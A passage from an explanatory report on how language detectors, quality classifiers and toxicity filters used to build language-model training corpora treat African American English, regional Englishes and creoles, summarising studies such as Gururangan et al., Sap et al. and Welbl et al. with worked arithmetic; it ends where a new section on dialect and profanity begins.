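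Developers use very different cutoffs, so the researchers simulated two for each statistical filter. The lenient cutoff removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, and the strict one kept only the top 10%. CLD2 and langdetect gave too many pages the same score for this to work, so the researchers used a single cutoff for each, which removed 5.2% and 8.7% of pages, respectively.

CLD2 removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. It removed only 5.2% of pages overall, so Eastern Asia probably lost no more than about one page in eight. The region also has an unusual mix of websites. About 29% of its sites were in a group that mostly described manufacturing and equipment, and the detectors tended to give such pages low scores wherever they came from.

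The researchers used a regression to separate the effect of a site's location from that of its topic. A regression estimates how a score changes with one characteristic while the others stay fixed. This one included topic, page length, continent, whether the owner was an individual or an organisation, and whether the site came from one of five core English-speaking countries (the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand). Pages from Asia still scored lowest with all four detectors. With fastText, an Indian page scored about 0.19 standard deviations below an American page of the same topic and length.

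In the same regression, fastText scored African pages only 0.03 standard deviations below American pages. This is hard to reconcile with what Jurgens and colleagues found for Nigerian tweets. Perhaps people who build a website with an "about" page write more formally than people who tweet. South Africa also supplied nearly a third of the African sites, and its English may differ less from the English in the detectors' training data.

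These characteristics are weak predictors of any one page's score. In the regression, they together accounted for 17.5% of the variation in fastText's scores, 6% in CLD3's and only about 1% in CLD2's and langdetect's.

Lucy and colleagues found that some paragraphs the detectors scored as non-English were English with many names of products, people or places. Others were in another language, such as Chinese on East Asian sites and Polish on East European ones. The regional gap therefore arises partly because detectors misjudge English and partly because a multilingual page is judged as a whole. Removing low-scoring paragraphs instead of pages would help with the second cause but not the first.

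### Results that cut the other way

Language detectors gave individuals' pages higher English scores than organisations' pages. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organisations can pay editors and individuals write more casually. FastText's lenient cutoff removed 10% of organisations' pages and 8% of individuals', and the strict cutoff removed 92% and 83%. Businesses had more product listings, which detectors score poorly. This may explain part of the gap, but individuals also scored higher within 84% of topics.

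People who described themselves as "christian", "missionary" or "mummy" had some of the largest shares of their pages in fastText's top tenth, while lighting designers and cinematographers lost some of the largest shares of theirs under the lenient cutoff. Prose about faith or family gives a detector more ordinary English to score than a portfolio of film credits does. This pattern counts against the idea that detectors penalise informal writing in general, but it is weaker evidence about dialect, since a chatty blog can be in entirely mainstream English.

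National income did not predict scores either. A country's gross domestic product correlated weakly with its fastText and CLD3 scores, but the correlation disappeared without China, which has a very large economy and low scores. Scores also overlapped heavily between countries where English is an official language and those where it is not. The income result differs from what Jurgens and colleagues found on Twitter, but they used human development, which is a different measure from total output. India, for example, ranks much higher on total output than on human development.

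The Gopher rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia, the most of any region, compared with 26% from Northern Europe. They removed slightly more pages by organisations (28.3%) than by individuals (25.9%). The rule that removed the most pages, about 20%, was a length limit of 50 to 100,000 words, which doesn't depend on grammar. Another 13% were too repetitive, and nearly 10% contained fewer than two of eight common words such as "the", "be" and "with" (some pages broke several rules). Respelling "that" as "dat" could remove one of a short post's matches, but African American English uses most of the eight words constantly. Removal rates varied much more by subject than by region, from 19% of pages for law firms to 47% for fashion.

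### Why place is a poor substitute for dialect

The locations in *AboutMe* are uncertain, and they reveal little about how a site's owner writes. In a hand check of 200 "about" pages, roughly 79% of the sites with a location came from or operated in the country that the page mentioned most. The study did not infer race, and it counts writers from both Memphis and Minneapolis as Northern American, so it has no result for African American English.

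A more serious limitation is that every page in the sample had already scored above 0.5 for English with fastText. That excluded the pages whose dialect or mixed language lowered their scores the most, so the real gaps could be wider. For the same reason, the study can't show whose pages CCNet's 0.5 cutoff excludes.

### Newer detectors and English-based creoles

Recent benchmarks show that detectors still perform poorly on informal text. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested eight detectors using F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses a language or assigns it wrongly. GlotLID scored 93.3 on professionally translated sentences and 71.8 on tweets, though the two sets cover different languages. The detectors rarely named both languages in sentences that mixed two, and none did so even 1% of the time for English mixed with Hindi. They recognised one of the two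 in roughly half of cases, with a bias towards dominant languages such as English, so some mixed pages may still pass an English filter.

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested detectors on 373,230 lines of web text labelled by volunteers, which is closer to what a pretraining filter processes. The best detector averaged an F1 of 79.3 across the languages it covered, and most scored between 57 and 73. Neither benchmark reports results by variety of English. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues say that detectors perform worse on non-standard English, but they cite the 2017 tweet dataset as evidence, not their own results.

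Some older evidence covers varieties outside the United States. After Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor retrained langid.py on tweets, it recognised 96.8% of English tweets from the United States as English, compared with 93.4% from the Philippines and 83.3% from Malaysia. The Philippine and Malaysian figures are rough because each is based on only about 90 tweets.

Creoles are difficult for language detectors because they share so many words with English. According to estimates in *CamSpokenNLI* (2026), 80–85% of Cameroon Pidgin English vocabulary is English. *KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* (2025) cites earlier work in which Nigerian Pidgin was among the hardest languages to detect at scale. When Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used langid.py to remove stray English from their data in other languages, it mistook so much Nigerian Pidgin for English that they had to exempt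 Pidgin from the check. Their finished benchmark contains only two lines of Nigerian Pidgin.

A detector with no label for Nigerian Pidgin has to give it another label, most likely English. *FineWeb2* calls this an "out-of-model cousin" error, and its developers chose GlotLID partly because a detector that covers more languages makes fewer such errors. The error lets creole text into an English corpus. A detector that has the label can separate Pidgin pages into their own corpus, but it can also mislabel Nigerian English as Pidgin, especially when a writer uses a few Pidgin words.

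Singapore English, or Singlish, poses a similar difficulty. *Investigating model performance in language identification* (2023), a study of speech, reports that systems misidentified English more often when it contained local words such as "lah" and "makan" (to eat). *Disentangling Codemixing in Chats* (2025) tried fastText on chat messages that mixed languages, then switched to a large language model, partly because it could handle Singlish. That approach is practical for a collection of chats, but on billions of web pages it would cost far more than fastText and might not be more accurate. In tests by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91.8 across 76 widely covered languages, slightly below GlotLID's 93.5.

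## The GPT-3 quality classifier tested on school newspapers

A page that passes the English check may still get a low score from a quality classifier. OpenAI built an influential one to choose web text for its language model GPT-3, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes how it works.

### How the classifier scores a page

The developers trained the classifier using Wikipedia, books and WebText as examples of good text. WebText is a collection of pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. The bad examples were unfiltered Common Crawl, which also contains many good pages. The classifier therefore learned to tell edited or popular writing from random web pages, which is not quite the same as telling good writing from bad.

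It uses logistic regression, a method that adds up a weight for each word and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

z = b + Σ (wⱼ × xⱼ)

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here xⱼ is how often word j appears on the page, wⱼ is that word's weight, and b is a constant. Words that are more common in the good examples than in Common Crawl tend to get positive weights.

Suppose that the rest of a blog post gives z = 0, which is a score of 0.5. If the writer adds "my" and "lol", with weights of −1 each, the score falls to 0.12. If she adds "president" and "election" instead, with weights of +1 each, it rises to 0.88. (These weights are invented.)

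OpenAI did not use a fixed cutoff. For each page, the software drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small numbers and a few large ones, and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 − score. With the function that the developers used, the chance of keeping a page is

p(keep) = (2 − score)^(−α), with α = 9

The post with "president" and "election" has a 36% chance of staying, while the post with "my" and "lol" has a 0.3% chance, a hundredfold difference caused by two words. The random draw lets in only a few pages that look unlike the good examples. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, puts the share of pages that GPT-3's filter discarded at about 98.7%.

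The setting α strongly affects whether low-scoring pages are kept. *The Pile* (2021), which documents an open corpus, describes the same rule with α = 3. At that setting, a page that scores zero has a 12.5% chance of being kept, compared with 0.2% under OpenAI's setting.

This method does not refer to dialect. African American English is so rare in Common Crawl that many of its distinctive spellings may have weights close to zero. They would then lower a page's score mainly by replacing words that would have raised it. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that, among the good examples, such classifiers give higher scores to those that least resemble the ordinary web. This puts casual posts in any variety of English at a disadvantage.

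### 910,000 articles by high school students

OpenAI never released its classifier, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from the published description. They used a public copy of WebText, in which the four largest sources are the BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. Their version scores pairs of words as well as single words. On text it had not seen, it separated the high-quality collections from Common Crawl with an F1 of 90.4%. This shows that it can perform the task OpenAI described, but nobody outside the company can check whether it gives the same scores as the original.

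The researchers then needed texts of one kind, by writers whose circumstances they could estimate. They chose high school newspapers because a school's address can be matched to government data about the area. They collected articles from schools that used the same website template and removed schools with fewer than 100 articles. This left 910,000 articles from 1,410 high schools in 1,329 ZIP codes, published between 2010 and 2019.

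For 968 of the schools, they ran a regression on the average score of each school's articles. These characteristics had a statistically significant effect:

| Characteristic | Coefficient | What it means for the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the county's population in rural areas | −0.069 | 6.9 points lower in a wholly rural county than in a wholly urban one |
| Share of adults with a bachelor's degree | 0.059 | 0.6 points higher for every 10 percentage points |
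| Median home value | 0.010 | 1 point higher for each doubling |
| Number of students | 0.006 | 0.6 points higher for each doubling |
| Public school | 0.015 | 1.5 points higher than a private school |

A point is one hundredth of the scale from 0 to 1. Each effect is small, but they can add up. The coefficients predict a gap of about 14 points between a school of 250 students in a wholly rural county, where homes cost $100,000 and 15% of adults have degrees, and a school of 2,000 students in a wholly urban county, where homes cost $800,000 and 60% of adults have degrees.

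Gururangan and colleagues measured articles' scores but did not simulate which articles GPT-3's filter would have kept. Under OpenAI's rule, raising an article's score from 0.24 to 0.38 would about double its chance of being kept, from 0.6% to 1.3%, but the filter would still almost certainly remove it. The characteristics they studied explain only 14% of the variation in scores between schools, so a school's location is a poor guide to its score.

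### Subject matters more than place

An article's topic has a much larger effect. In a separate regression on 10,000 opinion articles, a piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and a piece about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" subtracted 5.

The regression on schools did not include article topic, so some of the rural disadvantage could come from what rural papers cover, for example if they print more notices about graduating students and less national politics. The researchers reproduce a report on Nike's campaign with the American football player Colin Kaepernick, which scored 0.99, and an interview with a student about to graduate, which scored 0.001. The interview is chatty, with advice such as "turn in your dang work!", but it uses mainstream English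 grammar.

The researchers also compared the scores with three ways people judge writing. They found no significant difference in scores between articles from news outlets that fact-checkers consider reliable and those from outlets they consider unreliable. One article claiming that Germany was starving unvaccinated people scored 0.93. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction and novels, and even lower than fan fiction.

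The third comparison used 12,100 essays from the Test of English as a Foreign Language, an exam for people learning the language. The classifier's scores correlated only weakly with examiners' marks (0.12) and depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, while essays on whether to travel with a tour guide averaged 0.05. Perhaps the tour question led people to write about their own holidays.

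Unsurprisingly, a classifier trained to recognise news and encyclopedia articles fails to detect false news or good poetry. The results are evidence against treating its score as a general measure of quality, although the name "quality filter" suggests that it is one.

### From schools to dialects

Lucy and colleagues cite the newspaper study as evidence that quality filters can disfavour writing by "minoritized populations". For race and dialect, that goes beyond what the study found. When the regression included each school's racial make-up, the coefficient for the share of Black students was −0.009, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. It would mean a gap of less than one point between a school with no Black students and a school with only Black students. The coefficient for the share of Hispanic students, −0.020, was also indistinguishable from zero. Schools with more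 Asian students scored higher, perhaps because they tend to be in wealthier areas.

This also does not show that the classifier is free of dialect bias. A student who speaks African American English at home will usually write for the school paper in mainstream English, and a teacher may edit the article. The study did not measure how much dialect the articles contain, and they probably contain very little. The classifier could therefore penalize African American English heavily even if it does not penalize Black students' articles.

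The exam essays come closer to a test of grammar, because weaker learners make more errors. With the exam question held constant, the classifier scored essays with high marks about 7.5 points above those with low marks, but neither group differed significantly from essays with middling marks. The advertising question alone raised scores by 67 points. If dialect grammar affected scores about as much as learners' errors do, a text's subject would affect them far more. But learners' errors are not a dialect, and the exam essays contain none of the slang or respelling that often comes with dialect online.

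There is better evidence that these classifiers sort pages by subject and genre. Lucy and colleagues ran the rebuilt classifier on their 10.3 million websites, then retrained it with different good examples. With OpenAI's mix of good examples, 38% of correspondents' pages scored in the top tenth, and 33% of home inspectors' pages scored in the bottom tenth. When the good examples came only from links on Reddit, the classifier favoured game developers' pages. With Wikipedia alone, it favoured those of sopranos and conductors, and the pages it dropped most often included those of people who called themselves "mama" or "momma".

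Lucy and colleagues also found a small link between occupational prestige and score, with pages by people in less prestigious jobs scoring lower. But individuals' pages generally did better than organisations' pages, as they had with the language detectors, so the classifiers do not simply give amateurs' pages lower scores.

A quality classifier can also reject well-edited text that differs from its good examples. Gao filtered Common Crawl at several levels of strictness using a classifier whose good examples were Reddit-linked pages. As the filter became stricter, the share of pages resembling books and medical abstracts eventually fell. If the classifier had been selecting good writing of every kind, that share should have risen. Dialect writing is likely to be filtered out for the same reason, since it differs even more from the news articles that dominate the good examples.

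### Newer classifiers and educational value

Developers have since changed which texts they use as examples of good writing. The classifiers for DCLM and *Olmo 3* use instructions with answers from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection written mostly by language models, and plain-language explanations from popular answers on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. *MiniCPM4* (2025) lists the same two kinds of example and adds textbook-style passages written by a language model.

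Answers on Reddit are informal, so this kind of classifier might score a casual post higher than GPT-3's did. But all its examples of good text explain something or carry out a request. The Memphis blogger's story about a family cookout does neither, so it might still score low.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) introduced FineWeb-Edu, a corpus filtered using a language model's ratings instead of a collection of good examples. The developers used Meta's Llama 3 to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. Rating every page this way would cost too much, so they trained a small classifier to predict the ratings and ran it on the whole corpus. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a cutoff of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%, and a cutoff of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion.

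Filtering by educational value would exclude most conversation even if the rater ignored dialect. People write African American English mainly in messages, posts, stories and lyrics, rarely in textbooks. A story about a cookout teaches no school subject whether the writer says "he be cooking" or "he usually cooks". Most mainstream pages fail too. In a sample of 100,000 pages, the average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier was 1.19.

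An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that a filter keeps 20% of explanatory pages and 1% of conversational pages, with no regard to dialect. Half of the mainstream pages are explanatory, but only 5% of the dialect pages are. The filter then keeps

mainstream: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1% = 10.5%

dialect: 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.95%

The classifier's retention ratio is about 0.19, far worse than the 0.62 for C4's word list. Retraining the classifier to ignore dialect grammar would not change the ratio. To raise it, the developers would have to keep more conversational text.

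### Whether the raters also penalise style

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite the sample of 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information, then scored both versions. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and two similar classifiers from Nvidia showed larger increases. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 7% of pages moved from a score of 2 or below to a passing score of 3. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

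Style therefore affects the score even when the information stays roughly the same. This makes a penalty for dialect more likely, since a rewrite in Wikipedia's style would also turn any dialect into mainstream English. But the rewriting changed layout, tone and organisation at once, and presumably few of the pages contained dialect. The experiment can't show how much of the increase, if any, came from grammar.

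Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked master's students to rate 100 pages using the language model's instructions. The students' ratings were 0.77 points lower on average, so the small classifier appears to have learned from the language model to score too generously. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pages, because the researchers chose pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting.

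Other research gives reason to suspect that language models would rate dialect lower. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models for negative associations with speakers of different varieties. All ten had raised negative associations with African American English when the speaker was a potential roommate, and nine did when the speaker was a neighbour. The models came from several parts of the world, so choosing a rater from another country would probably not avoid the problem.

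*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during later training, on matched texts in African American English and mainstream English. The models often scored the mainstream version higher, and their agreement with human preferences was 4% lower on the African American English texts. Reward models are the nearest parallel to a quality rater because they also assign a number to a text. However, they score how good an answer is, and a rater for educational value might respond differently.

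A direct test would take little work. Researchers could write the same short lesson in both varieties, such as how to smoke a brisket or why bread rises, and have speakers of African American English check the dialect version. If a rater gave the two versions different scores, their subject could not explain the difference. Deas and colleagues have run FineWeb-Edu's classifier and several older ones on African American English texts in their audit of training corpora.

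### Better scores for less computing

Developers use quality classifiers because models trained on the filtered data do well on the tests they care about. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025) reports that a model trained on 38 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu performed about as well as one trained on 350 billion unfiltered tokens. For a model of a given size, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the filter reduced it by about nine-tenths. That reduction could determine whether a university or small company can train a useful model.

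The gains from filtering have limits. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) points out that removing 90% of the data leaves too little for very long training runs. Mohri and colleagues expect filters to stop helping once developers have far more computing power.

Saving compute is also a weak reason to remove dialect in particular. If African American English makes up about 0.1% of pages and a filter keeps a tenth of all pages, adding back every dialect page would enlarge the corpus by only about 1%. Those pages would be hard to find, however, because the available dialect labels are unreliable.

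### Choosing filters by benchmark

Penedo and colleagues chose FineWeb's filters by training small models on differently filtered text and comparing the models' scores on eight benchmarks. These included MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the best ending to a passage). They wanted benchmarks on which small models scored above chance, improved steadily during training and got similar results when trained on different samples of the same data. These requirements were sensible, but they did not include coverage of different kinds of English.

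The questions in these benchmarks are almost entirely in mainstream English. A filter could therefore remove every page of African American English without lowering the benchmark score, as long as the same facts appeared elsewhere. If the filter also replaced conversation with science lessons, the score would probably rise. Developers who compare filters by these scores will tend to choose ones that favour mainstream English, even unintentionally.

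*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct version of the same process. Its method ranks pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and trains a classifier to find the top 10%, so a page counts as good if it resembles the test.

Benchmarks of this kind give developers no reason to keep dialect, but not much reason to remove it either, because there is so little of it. They mainly give developers reason to remove the kinds of text in which dialect appears.

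Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) provide evidence of that pressure in *Register Always Matters*. They trained separate models on different registers (kinds of text such as instructions, song lyrics and forum discussions) and tested them on the same benchmarks as Penedo and colleagues. Models trained on descriptions and how-to guides did best. Those trained on forum discussions and on speech did noticeably worse, and the one trained on lyrics did poorly. Adding discussion and speech to a mixture of the strongest registers lowered the resulting model's average score.

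Myntti and colleagues warn that their benchmarks disadvantage some registers because none tests skill with poetry or lyrics. This matters for African American English because many C4 pages that contain it share wording with hip hop lyrics. Formal writing did not always produce better models. Opinion pieces and reviews produced the fourth-best model, while news articles produced a weak one. GPT-3's classifier, which strongly favours news, may therefore not have selected the most useful text for these benchmarks.

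Developers could add a dialect test when they compare filters. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) has already put questions from MMLU and two other benchmarks into several dialects, and found that models answered the dialect versions less accurately. But small experimental models score only a little above chance on hard questions in any variety, so noise could easily hide a difference between dialects. Perplexity on dialect texts would give a clearer signal for models that small, although it would not show whether the model could answer a question.

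## Toxicity classifiers and what detoxifying a model costs on African American English

A toxicity classifier scores a whole passage, rather than deleting a page for a single word as a word list does. Researchers have relied most on the Perspective API, a free online classifier that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 29 that used it to filter training text for language models.

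### From human ratings to a filter

To build a toxicity classifier, developers ask people to read comments and mark the toxic ones. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. The developers then train a model to predict these marks from the text alone, and the model gives any new text a score between 0 and 1. To use it as a filter, they choose a threshold and remove everything that scores above it.

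It is tempting to read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that the text is toxic. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, and web pages are nothing like that. If the scores are accurate for such a collection, the odds that a web page is toxic are

odds = [s / (1 − s)] × [r / (1 − r)]

where s is the score and r is the true share of toxic pages. If 1% of pages are toxic, a score of 0.9 gives odds of 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11. Only one in twelve pages with that score would be toxic.

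A toxicity classifier has no information about who wrote a comment or who was meant to read it. It also reproduces any consistent mistake its annotators make, and they seem to make one about African American English.

### What annotators mark as offensive

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled, and used the dialect-alignment classifier to estimate each tweet's dialect. In both collections, tweets that resembled African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive" (correlations of 0.42 and 0.35).

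They then trained a classifier on each collection and counted its errors on tweets it had not seen. The false-positive rate for a given label is the share of tweets without that label to which the classifier wrongly assigns it.

| Error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection: wrongly labelled "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Smaller collection: wrongly labelled harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
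| Larger collection: wrongly labelled "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger collection: wrongly labelled harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The classifiers raised far more false alarms on African American English and missed more toxic tweets in white-aligned English. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have overlooked this problem, because the classifier trained on the smaller collection was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). The collection's makers had found its tweets by searching for terms from a hate speech dictionary, and more than three-quarters of the tweets were labeled "offensive". A classifier could therefore be right most of the time by giving that label to nearly every tweet in African American English.

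These rates depend on the crowdworkers' labels being correct. If the crowdworkers marked harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, the real false-positive rates are even higher.

Sap and colleagues asked annotators to judge 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. Annotators who saw only the text said that 42.5% of the African American English tweets could offend someone. The figure was 33.1% for those who saw the dialect and 30.1% for those who considered race. When annotators were asked whether the tweets offended them personally, only the prompt about race made a statistically significant difference, lowering the figure from 26.9% to 18.0%.

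About three-quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. The test also doesn't show which ratings were right. But the tweets had the same wording in every group, so the wording can't explain why the ratings fell.

The same study reports that Perspective scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95% for toxicity and "I saw him yesterday" at 6%. In African American English the two sentences can mean the same thing, because "his ass" can serve as a pronoun, but an annotator who doesn't know this sees only a swear word.

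### How much of the gap comes from swearing

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. They tested these classifiers on tweets by people whose language the dialect-alignment classifier strongly associated with Black or white neighbourhoods. Nine of 11 comparisons showed a higher rate of negative labels for the Black-aligned tweets. The classifier trained on the smaller of Sap's two collections showed the widest gaps, labelling 4.9% of Black-aligned tweets as hate speech and 17.3% as offensive, against 1.9% and 6.5% of white-aligned tweets.

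These figures are the shares of tweets that the classifiers flagged, not false-positive rates, because nobody had checked which tweets were really abusive. Black-aligned tweets might, for instance, contain more of the words that get any tweet flagged.

Davidson and colleagues tested this with two common words. The form of the n-word that ends in "a" appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "bitch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%. The classifier flagged nearly every tweet containing either word, whichever group it came from. It flagged 22.2% of all Black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a gap of 13.8 percentage points. The more frequent use of the two words in Black-aligned tweets therefore accounts for at most 3.3 points, or about a quarter of the gap. Other swear words presumably explain some of the rest, and harmless features of the dialect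 may too, but the study can't show how much.

Choosing more careful annotators might not be enough. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled one of the five datasets, but the classifier trained on it still flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones (2.3% against 1.2%).

### Equal toxicity, unequal losses

To see how unequal error rates would affect a corpus, suppose a developer has 10,000 pages in mainstream English and 10,000 in African American English, with 200 truly toxic pages in each group. At the chosen threshold, the filter catches 90% of the toxic pages in both groups. It also wrongly flags 4.5% of the non-toxic pages in mainstream English and 26% of those in African American English, the false-positive rates that Sap and colleagues found for "abusive" tweets.

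| | Mainstream English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic pages removed | 180 | 180 |
| Harmless pages removed | 441 | 2,548 |
| Pages kept | 9,379 | 7,272 |
| Harmless share of removed pages | 71% | 93% |

The retention ratio is 7,272 / 9,379, or about 0.78. Each group still has 20 toxic pages, so the filter has removed over 2,000 more harmless pages from the dialect group than from the other group with no gain in safety. Raising the threshold for all pages would keep many of them but let more toxic pages through. Raising it only for dialect pages would depend on unreliable dialect labels.

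Toxicity classifiers may have lower error rates on web pages than on tweets. Deas and colleagues later ran sixteen filters, including toxicity filters, on African American English texts.

### Four ways to detoxify GPT-2

Detoxification means making a language model less likely to produce abusive text. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tried four detoxification methods on the medium-sized version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. All four used online comments that people had labelled as toxic or nontoxic.

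Only one method, domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), trains the model further. GPT-2 reads nontoxic comments in the hope that it will forget the toxic text it learned earlier. The other three leave the trained model as it is and act while it writes:

- PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal calculations at each step.
- GeDi uses a second, smaller language model to make words that seem toxic less probable.
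- Output filtering has GPT-2 write ten continuations and keeps the least toxic.

Xu and colleagues took pairs of tweets with the same meaning in African American English and white-aligned English, and kept those that Perspective scored as nontoxic. They also collected 1,000 nontoxic tweets that mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim", and measured perplexity on each set. They left output filtering out of this test because it chooses among finished texts and doesn't change the probabilities that perplexity measures.

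Detoxification raised perplexity on all the nontoxic tweets, but more on African American English and identity mentions than on white-aligned English. PPLM made perplexity 2.1 times as high on white-aligned tweets and 4.3 times as high on identity mentions. The 4.3 figure is for tweets about minority groups, not tweets in African American English.

Detoxification with GeDi produced the most extreme result for African American English. GPT-2's perplexity on the dialect was already about three times its perplexity on white-aligned English before detoxification, and it was almost 400 times as high at GeDi's strongest tested setting.

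GeDi's arithmetic helps explain such an extreme number. In simplified form, the method gives each possible next word a weight of

p(word) × p(nontoxic | text so far and word)^ω

where ω sets the strength. Suppose the second model is undecided about a spelling such as "disrespectin" and gives it a 50% chance of being nontoxic. With ω at 0.3, the word keeps 81% of its original weight. With ω at 30, the default, it keeps less than a billionth. Xu and colleagues found that the default made perplexity nearly infinite, so they used 0.3 when comparing GeDi with the other methods. The ratio of 400 shows what happens when someone turns the method up very high, and it can't stand in for the effect of removing pages from a corpus.

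DAPT is the closest of the four to data filtering because it changes what the model has learned. The parallel is imperfect, though, because GPT-2 had already been trained on unfiltered text, and the extra training also shifted it towards the style of online comments, which could make any tweet harder to predict.

Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare continuations from the detoxified models with those from the original GPT-2, using the first halves of 50 tweets in each variety as prompts. Every method reduced toxicity, and every method except DAPT made the writing less fluent. Quality was worse after African American English prompts, where all the detoxified models tended to change the subject. With so few prompts, the comparison between methods is rough, but DAPT, the method most like data filtering, seems to have harmed fluency less than the others.

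### Filtering C4 by toxicity before training

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind ran a more direct test in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They scored the pages of C4 with Perspective, removed those above a threshold, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the rest. They did this at three thresholds and compared the results with a model trained on all of C4. Google had already filtered C4 with its word list, so the experiment measures the additional effect of a toxicity filter.

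To measure toxicity, they gave each model 100,000 opening passages from the web and had it continue each one 25 times. The last three columns show how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Threshold | Share of C4 kept | Toxic prompts | Nontoxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 9% |
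| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 4% |

Filtering reduced toxicity, and human raters also found the filtered models' text less toxic. But all three thresholds were very strict. Welbl and colleagues note that comment moderation more often uses thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9. Only 0.6% of C4's pages scored 0.5 or more, so the strictest filter removed 78% of the corpus to address toxicity that was mostly in a tiny part of it. Filtering at 0.5 might have harmed the model much less, but they didn't train a model that way.

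The filter may also have scored only the opening of each page. Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of any text, roughly a quarter of an average C4 page. Unless the researchers split pages into pieces, it would have missed abuse further down.

Filtering the model's output reduced toxicity more than the strictest filter on its training data. When the unfiltered model wrote up to four continuations and a separate classifier chose among them, toxicity rates fell to 31% for toxic prompts, 5% for nontoxic prompts and 1% with no prompt. Developers who only want to stop a model from producing abuse can therefore filter its output without removing dialect from the corpus, although a biased classifier could still reject dialect in the output.

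### What the filtered models lost

Welbl and colleagues measured the effect of detoxification using loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity. The unfiltered model's loss was 5.53 on African American English tweets and 4.77 on white-aligned tweets, which correspond to perplexities of about 252 and 118. The model was therefore much worse on the dialect before any toxicity filtering. Filtering raised the loss on both, and more so on African American English.

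Filtering also hurt performance on text about minority groups. On sentences from Wikipedia, the unfiltered model had nearly the same loss for male and female actors (3.412 and 3.414), but the filtered models did worse on the sentences about women. The unfiltered model had a lower loss on sentences about Hispanic Americans than on those about European Americans (3.46, against 3.68), yet filtering hurt performance most on the sentences about Hispanic Americans. A likely cause is that toxicity classifiers treat the names of some groups as signs of toxicity. Dialect can't be the cause, because these sentences are in mainstream English.

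Once a model produces little real abuse, most of what the classifier still flags is false positives. Among texts that Perspective scored above 0.5, 30.2% of those from the most strictly filtered model contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% of those from the unfiltered model. Human raters judged most of the filtered models' highest-scoring texts to be harmless.

Speakers of African American English also benefited somewhat from the filter. Human raters scored the models' continuations of tweets on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). With the strictest filter, the average score fell from 0.11 to 0.02 after African American English tweets and from 0.10 to 0.04 after white-aligned tweets. The raters saw only 100 texts for each combination of model and dialect, so the difference between the dialects could be chance. Perspective, by contrast, still scored the filtered model's continuations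 as toxic more often after African American English prompts (22%) than after white-aligned ones (14%). Some of that gap is probably due to the classifier's bias and not the model's behaviour.

### Separating dialect from profanity

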